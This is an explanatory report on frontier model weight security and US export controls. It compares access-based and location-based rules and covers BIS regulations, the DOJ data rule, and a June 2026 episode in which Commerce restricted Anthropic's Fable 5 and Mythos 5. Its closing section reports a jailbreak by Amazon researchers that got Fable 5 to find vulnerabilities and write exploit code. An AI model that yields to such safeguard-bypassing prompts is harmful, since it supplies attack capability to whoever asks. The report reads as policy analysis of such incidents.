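# Frontier model weight security: controlling who has access or where servers sit

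## Model weights, access to them, and what counts as an export

Frontier model weight security is the protection of the most capable AI models against theft and unauthorised copying. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. Developers keep the file on servers in data centres, while customers and staff use the model over a network, often from other countries.

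Company security policies and export controls, the laws by which a government restricts what goes abroad, both limit who may access model weights. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. Export law is traditionally based on the assumption that a controlled item moves from one country to another. But people in one country can now use or administer a model hosted in another, and officials, companies and lawyers disagree over whether the rules should depend on who can access the weights or where the servers are.

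### What a copied file gives away

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list, but the government never enforced the rule. The framework explains that engineers first write a model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. The output means almost nothing until the model is trained on huge amounts of data, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. BIS singled out the weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train.

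Most of the money also goes into training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

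Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters and usage logs that the developer runs around its own service. The new holder can use the model without restrictions, retrain it for harmful purposes or study it to build a competitor, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The developer also cannot recall the file. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a model that was among the best of its day, a Meta language model in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral. However, frontier weights run to terabytes, so unauthorised copying is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document.

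### Five things that people call access

Holding a copy of the weights, as just described, is the only form of access that puts the model wholly beyond the developer's control. People in the debate often conflate it with four other forms.

Privileged access means the right to administer the machines, storage or encryption keys. An administrator with this access may be able to copy the weight file even if they have never opened it. Few people need this access. RAND observed that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so a company can route that work through interfaces that resist copying.

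A company's researchers work with unreleased models, which may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. They also learn how the company builds its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, whereas technique is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. Securing the weight file does not prevent such a leak, and the loss can be large. The paper reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

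When a customer queries a model, the weights stay where they are, so the export concern is the answers. In tests described by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute put plain questions to public models from four leading US developers. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter US rules on military items and data. Customers can also gain some of a model's capability without its weights through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the replies.

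Renting chips is a separate case because the customer runs its own software on someone else's machines and doesn't need access to an American developer's model. Governments care about it because rented chips can train a rival model and could also provide the computing power to run a stolen one.

### Export, release, deemed export and licence

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States as an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

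A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, a compliance page for the university's staff, lists the exemptions for permanent residents and protected people. The ITAR are stricter about nationality. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

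"Release" has a narrower meaning than "access." A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing. In a 2016 rule discussed in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained that potential access alone is not a release. A security team, however, would treat an administrator who could copy the weights as a risk even if she never did so.

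A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. The EAR apply to almost everything in the United States and almost everything of American origin abroad, with exceptions such as published information. Many exports need no licence, because one is required only where a further provision imposes that requirement. No entry on the control list now covers model weights, because BIS formally withdrew its 2025 rule in November 2026. The agency can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

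How the existing definitions apply to weights is partly unsettled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. But the deemed-export definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so the deemed-export rule would not cover weight files if a court classified them as object code. Querying a model is a much weaker fit because the customer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

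### Four places to draw the line

A rule about weights can depend on where the file is or is going, who gets access to it, or who owns the company involved. Under current law, the second depends on nationality and immigration status. The third is a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, wherever the company operates. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on rented computing power, uses this test. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or "Country Group D:5". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

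The remaining test is possession of decryption keys, and the EAR already contain a version of it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, sending unclassified technology or software abroad, or storing it there, is not an export if the data stay encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets a federal standard or is equally effective, and no third party gets the means to decrypt. Access to the encrypted file is not a release either. But anyone who hands over a password or key, knowing that this will release the technology, needs the same authorisation as for handing over the technology itself.

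This provision comes closest of all the current ones to a pure access rule, but it still restricts location, because the owner may not intentionally store the encrypted file in a D:5 country. It is also limited in practice, because weights must be decrypted for a model to answer a prompt, so encryption protects them more easily in storage or in transit than in use. Confidential computing is an attempt to close that gap with special hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

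Access controls are easy to confuse with nationality rules, but they restrict people by their credentials rather than their passports. An American administrator with full rights can copy the weights, and a foreign researcher without those rights cannot.

### Weights in Virginia

Suppose an American company keeps its weights on a server in Virginia, and BIS has listed them as controlled technology that requires a licence for export to any foreign country. As long as only Americans in the United States handle the weights, there is no export. The company then adds an administrator who logs in from Toronto, a Chinese researcher in its San Francisco office, and a second copy in Malaysia, run by American staff. The table shows whether each test alone would catch the new arrangement.

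| Arrangement | Place | Person | Company ownership | Decryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator in Toronto | Only if the weights travel to her | Only if she is a foreign person | No | Only if she can decrypt |
| Chinese researcher in San Francisco | No | Yes, unless a permanent resident or protected person | No | Only if the researcher can decrypt |
| Second copy in Malaysia | Yes | No | No | Not while American staff alone can decrypt |

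In the Toronto case, the server never moves, so a test based only on its location would miss an export. If the administrator restarts machines and cannot decrypt anything, BIS's definitions give no basis for calling her work a release. If she opens the weights on her own screen or downloads them, she has exported them to Canada, even if she is an American citizen. If she is an Indian citizen living in Toronto, this may also count as a deemed reexport to India (a deemed reexport is the equivalent of a deemed export for releases outside the United States).

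If a Chinese citizen working as a researcher in San Francisco read the weights, that would be a deemed export to China, but no licence would be needed if the researcher had a green card. A researcher who only queries an unreleased model does not see the weights, though some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology.

Malaysia is the reverse case, because the staff are all American but the weights have left the country. Sending the weights in encrypted form could fall under the exemption for encrypted data, but that exemption covers only sending, taking and storing, and the staff must decrypt the weights to run the model. Later transfers among Americans within Malaysia do not count as exports so long as no foreign person learns the contents. Ownership affects the hardware rules, because since November 2026 advanced chips have needed a licence for Malaysia unless they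 go to companies with an American headquarters or parent and the exporter files reports.

### Two forms of the thesis, and who holds them

The strong argument for access-based rules is that location does not matter once a company controls access. On this view, if everyone who can read the copy in Malaysia can also read the one in Virginia, the two are equally safe and the law should treat them alike. A single serious risk that comes with the site and that access controls cannot remove would refute this claim. The weak argument is that regulators and companies should start with who can copy the weights, then add conditions on location where these reduce a remaining risk. Refuting it would require showing that the location of servers accounts for more of the danger than the people with access do.

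People support access-based rules for different reasons. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that laboratories vet employees according to what they can access, with light screening for most staff and the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It aims to keep foreign researchers, citing an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Officials worried about China want access rules to close a gap in export controls. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology.

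Both regulators and legislators have supported controls based on location. Regulators justified the 2025 weights rule on the grounds that sending advanced models to any foreign destination, even an ally, raises the risk of theft or diversion, though they accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve customers well. In Congress, sponsors of the Chip Security Act want exporters to verify where advanced chips end up, through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. Checking a chip's location is useful because smugglers have to physically move it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track chips. The industry's trade association called the requirement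 potentially infeasible.

Many AI developers also rely on location, but for the opposite purpose. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that they argue the technology stays on American servers, so the duty to comply should fall mainly on users and downstream access, not on the company that hosts the model. A boundary based on location is also easier for a cloud business to apply than one based on each user's nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if existing law lets BIS regulate remote access, its jurisdiction could extend to a wide range of dealings with foreigners that export controls have historically not covered.

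## What the rules say: lines drawn by place, person and owner

Export controls have historically not covered remote computing, largely because of an advisory opinion BIS issued in January 2009. In that opinion, a written answer to a question about how the rules apply, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the customer, and that the customer is the exporter of any data it moves through the machines. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

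BIS treated hosted software in much the same way, separating use from possession years before anyone proposed a control on weights. According to Wiley Rein, several BIS opinions found no export when a company kept commercial or dual-use software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A customer in Paris who queries a model in Virginia seems to meet those conditions, unless the customer downloads the weights.

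In a 2011 opinion, BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff might see controlled technology that a customer has stored on its machines. BIS concluded that it does not, because the provider is not the exporter of the customer's data. This is awkward for a developer that keeps its weights in a rented cloud, because the provider has no duty under that opinion to get licenses for its foreign administrators, and the developer may not know who they are.

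### Encryption and keys

In 2016, BIS addressed that problem by adding an exemption for encrypted data, § 734.18 of the EAR. Data qualify if they stay encrypted from the sender's "in-country security boundary" to the recipient's, and the sender and recipient may be the same company. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights with a provider abroad, outside the arms-embargoed countries, without checking the nationalities of the provider's administrators, as long as none of them can decrypt it.

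The exemption is easy to lose. It no longer applies if a provider decrypts the file along the way, for example to scan it. It also doesn't cover a private corporate network that carries the unencrypted file from Virginia to Malaysia, because each boundary has to lie within one country. National borders therefore determine where the encryption must begin and end, even though this part of the EAR depends less on geography than any other.

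The companion provision, § 734.19, covers "access information", the EAR's term for decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Handing over a key requires the same authorisation as sending the technology it unlocks, so the provision adds no licence requirement of its own. If a company may send a file to France without a licence, it may send the key there too. The rule's effect therefore depends on the control on the underlying technology, and for model weights that control was written but never enforced.

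### Entry 4E091, January 2025 to November 2026

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the only attempt to list model weights as a controlled item. BIS added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations.

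BIS combined several tests in the rule. A company would have needed a licence to send listed weights to any foreign country, which is a test of place. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries move weights to most of the world, which is a test of ownership. The exception applied only if the receiving facility met security requirements. BIS also excluded releases to certain employees, so a developer would not have needed a licence for every foreign engineer who worked with the weights. Officials evidently did not think any single test was enough, and they were unwilling to apply the deemed-export rule to laboratories in full.

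The security requirements came from the validated end user programme, under which BIS approves data centres in advance. They covered physical security, cybersecurity and personnel. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, companies generally had to comply from 15 May 2025, and the baseline security duties for approved data centres would begin on 15 January 2026.

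In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS said it was abandoning enforcement of the rule and planned to write a different one. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts of the rule that restated older guidance. One of those parts was the headquarters test for chips. BIS (2026) settled the point in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. The licence requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country was older than the rule, so it stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing the rule's location test. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement applies to every destination outside the United States.

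BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. Unpublished American weights remain subject to the EAR, but no entry specifically covers them. A company needs a licence to export them only if the destination is under a broad embargo, the recipient is on a restricted list, the company knows of a prohibited use such as weapons development, or BIS has sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. A developer that sold a copy of its best model to an unlisted commercial firm abroad might well not break any export rule. The developer's chip supplier faces much stricter rules, described next.

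### Section 744.24: the rule on rented computing

The rule that abolished 4E091 also added § 744.24, which controls the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and the other listed countries. BIS attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

Section 744.24 covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies when a supplier exports them, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product is exempt from the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply under § 744.24, so a listed chip stays controlled even after someone has built it into a foreign machine.

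The supplier must then ask who will use the data centre. The headquarters test applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a company from Macau or a D:5 country, whatever the individual user's citizenship. A French engineer's use counts if she logs in for the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, but a Chinese citizen's use does not count if he logs in for a Dutch company with a Dutch parent. The deemed-export rule, which is part of the same regulations, would give the opposite answer for each of them.

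A licence is required only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately ignores the facts. BIS also requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and exporters to check their customers thoroughly, and to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. Ownership is the part of the test most open to evasion, because it is harder to see than a building. A shell company with a convincing owner in Dubai could defeat the test without moving any chips.

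The section applies only when aggregate computing power exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The table converts the threshold into a chip count, using the manufacturers' published speeds for 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
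|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 2,615 × 8 = 20,920 | 12,000,000 ÷ 20,920 = 573.6, so 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so 334 |

BIS has set the limit far below what a frontier training run needs. A customer with 758 H200s, about 95 servers of eight chips each, would need more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, assuming the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers. The low limit makes it hard for a Chinese laboratory to assemble a large cluster from medium-sized rentals.

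Someone who only wants to run a stolen model needs much less. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server of eight holds about 1.1 terabytes, and three servers would hold a two-terabyte model with room to spare. Those 24 chips are roughly 3 percent of the threshold. The section restricts the training of rival models, but it would stop a thief from using stolen weights only if the thief wanted to serve a great many users.

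A data-centre company cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading one customer over several buildings, because computing power counts together across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider whether BIS might add their sites together, and whether to keep computing for companies from the listed countries separate. It also recommends that industry comment on the threshold and the aggregation method in particular. On a literal reading, though, a customer that rented 700 H200s from each of two unconnected operators would stay under the limit at both.

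The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The party making the transfer must apply, even if it had no part in the original purchase. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, are exempt.

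Data centres that were already serving such companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In the May guidance, BIS had told bona fide operators who otherwise complied with the EAR that they did not have to stop what they were doing. Many had presumably relied on the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster calls some of the claims in the new rule about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Wiley Rein reads the rule as materially narrowing the old position on cloud services, but not completely reversing it.

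### Where place still counts

The same November rule also controls exports by destination. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American-owned companies must file monthly reports to stay exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Governments can put pressure on each other over what happens in their territories but cannot do the same with scattered remote users, which may be the best practical reason for keeping some geography in the rules.

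The limits of § 744.24 are geographical too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) observe in *No Red Flags*, an analysis of the chip controls, that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Although the section is meant to control access, BIS still licenses only the movement of hardware, through exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip sold in Texas that stays there involves none of these, and a customer in Shanghai can rent it under the old understanding that computing capacity is not an export.

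### The remote-user lists of January 2026

BIS had already tried regulating remote users in a rule that loosened export controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers the H200, the MI325X and less advanced chips bound for China and Macau. BIS had reviewed applications to export these chips under a presumption of denial, but from 15 January 2026 it would consider them case by case if the exporter met a series of conditions.

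Several conditions concern access. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users of the rented computing power who are located in eight places, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, or whose company or ultimate parent is headquartered there. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out military and other prohibited users, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. Naming a Chinese customer on the list does not in itself block the licence, but BIS and other agencies use the list when they decide whether to grant it. They depend on the exporter to obtain the information from a buyer in China.

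One condition applies to buyers that rent out computing power. Unless BIS authorises it, neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on the exported chips with any user not disclosed in the licence application. They also may not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These rules cover models that foreign companies train on American hardware, and don't protect an American developer's weights from theft. BIS attached them to a licence that the buyer wanted, which let it restrict both possession of weights and remote use of models without defining a technical threshold for either.

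Under the January rule, BIS would review exports of a chip to users in China case by case, but kept the presumption of denial for exports of the same chip to a Chinese company's site in a third country. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. Concern about access cannot explain this difference, since the company could use either site over a network. The rule's conditions suggest that BIS cared more about export volume and American supply. Exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers, and the exporter had to show that they would not delay American orders.

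### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS's legal authority makes it difficult to regulate remote use directly instead of through chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as BIS notes in its January rule, but it does not mention remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add a fourth activity, a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location.

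With this authority, BIS could regulate a customer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Texas. It could also settle whether remote use of a controlled model needs a licence, at least for models it put on the control list. The bill alone would do neither. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which users, items and amounts need a licence, and would again have to decide whether to define restricted users by passport, residence or employer.

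The House voted on the bill in January, but it has not become law. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as legislation "on the way".

### The Justice Department's rule on personal data

Outside export control, the Justice Department's data security rule, 28 CFR Part 202, was built around access from the start. It took effect in April 2025 and protects large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as genomes, health records and precise locations, along with certain government-related data. Model weights are not a protected category, but the rule's access-based design is relevant to them.

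The department defines access to include the ability to read, copy or decrypt data, whether or not the person ever uses it. A company must also decide whether someone has access without taking any security measures into account. Security teams think about administrators in much the same way. Under the EAR, by contrast, potential access alone does not count as a release.

The rule restricts dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in six countries of concern (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), companies at least half owned by such companies or by those countries' governments, foreigners who work for any of these, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. The department can add others by name. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. The definition includes a German citizen who lives in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen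 who lives in Berlin and works for a German company. Anyone in the United States counts as a US person. The Chinese researcher in San Francisco would therefore not be a covered person while she was there, even though her reading of controlled weights would be a deemed export.

The deemed-export rule treats citizenship as a sign of where knowledge will eventually go, while the Justice Department looks at who can compel or pay a person now. A government has more power over someone who lives in its territory or works for its companies. The Justice Department's approach seems better suited to a theft that takes an afternoon, but it doesn't account for an employee in California whose family a foreign government can threaten.

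The department bans some transactions outright, including the sale of protected data to covered persons. It permits supplier, employment and investment agreements that give them access if the company meets security requirements set by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These include login controls and measures, such as encryption or masking, that keep covered persons from seeing the data in usable form. A company can therefore employ a covered person if its systems prevent her from accessing the protected data.

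### Reach on paper and effect in practice

Legal texts are good evidence of what officials wanted to prevent and whom they believed they could lawfully reach. American officials have repeatedly written rules based on users, owners and keys, and nearly every time they have added conditions on place. But a text alone doesn't show whether a rule works. The AI Diffusion Rule contained the most detailed American control on weights so far, but BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows whether its mix of tests would have prevented any thefts.

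Officials did enforce controls on chips, but Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power still ended up in China. Part of their public evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Some of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. Servers must be carried across a border, where customs officers can count them, but no comparable records exist for copied weights.

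The November rule seems to have changed behaviour quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. It is too early to attribute this to the access test, because the headquarters-based control on rented computing and the licence requirement for the five countries took effect on the same day, and a supplier that stops shipping to Malaysia is complying with both.

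## June 2026: two weeks of nationality-based limits at Anthropic

Five months before the November rule, the Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two AI models by users' nationality. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for named exports. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The episode is a rough natural experiment because access suddenly depended on nationality for models already in use around the world.

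### From the first letter to the relaunch

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two models share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

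Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, and it turned both models off for every customer.

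| Date in 2026 | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for both models | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exemption for named organisations, Mythos 5 only | Off for everyone | Back for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Still off | No change |
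| 1 July | None | Back worldwide | Access restored |

The two letters are dated 14 days apart, but later accounts differ on how long the restriction lasted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives one week between the letters, and ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* describes a three-week restriction. Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X on 30 June, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days.

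### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Network and billing addresses show roughly where customers are, but they are poor evidence of citizenship. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt whatever their citizenship, so Anthropic might also have needed immigration papers from some users.

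Published accounts differ on who could have kept access under the order. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that only US citizens could have, while Mayer Brown describes a rule about foreign persons, which would have exempted green-card holders. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the controls covered any location outside the United States as well as foreign persons inside it. If querying a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would also have had to cut off American customers while they were abroad.

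Checking corporate accounts instead of individuals would not have solved the problem. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, depends on Anthropic's models for its platform. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As an American company, Legion would have passed an account check, and its Canadian developers would have kept the access that the order denied them.

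The rule was intended to keep adversaries out, but it also deprived close allies' governments of a tool for defending their networks. The UK's AI Security Institute could no longer use systems it was evaluating, and the US's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) received no warning, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on 12 June that it would not get access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that parts of the US National Security Agency had also lost Mythos 5, although this came during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

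Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access to an older model, Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It was unclear how Anthropic decided which Glasswing members could use it. Lutnick's order restricted two named products rather than all models above a capability threshold, so it did not cover this earlier version from the same family.

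### A list of organisations in place of nationality

Lutnick addressed his second letter, on 26 June, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. It ended the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he also reserved the right to change the requirements again. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

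Within two weeks, officials had replaced the limit based on nationality for Mythos 5 with one based on employer. A French engineer at a listed company could use the model if her employer let her. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards. Mythos 5 probably came back first because it had a small number of known users, whom officials could review one organisation at a time, while Fable 5 had gone to the general public.

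On the same day, Semafor reported, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners and planned to widen access in the following weeks. OpenAI avoided a shutdown by starting with a list of approved partners, so it had no existing users to sort. The contrast with Anthropic suggests that a company can apply a rule about its users at short notice only if it has already checked their identities and divided them into tiers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly told developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate users' nationality. But both lists sorted users by organisation, so the episode provides no working example of a nationality check on a large public service.

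### The reported bypass and the suspected Chinese access

The best-documented trigger for the order is a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

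If those results are right, keeping Fable 5 from China would not have denied Chinese users any ability that the Amazon researchers demonstrated. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its comparison covers only the examples in the report. A broader jailbreak might have unlocked abilities that the other models lack. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would remove a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

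The administration put much of the blame on Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that officials had told the company about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

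Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which consisted largely of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that recalling models over findings like this one would halt almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic does not mention a refusal to fix the problem in its longer account of 30 June, so Sacks's most specific allegation still rests on one side's account.

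Albergotti, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the White House also acted because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how officials knew. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls, and that it prohibits use of its products from within China.

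Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This is compatible with Albergotti's report but does little to confirm it, because the regulation Lutnick used requires a finding of that kind of risk.

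In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the government had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials may still have thought the safeguards too weak for so capable a model, but Kessler gave the committee no test results showing this.

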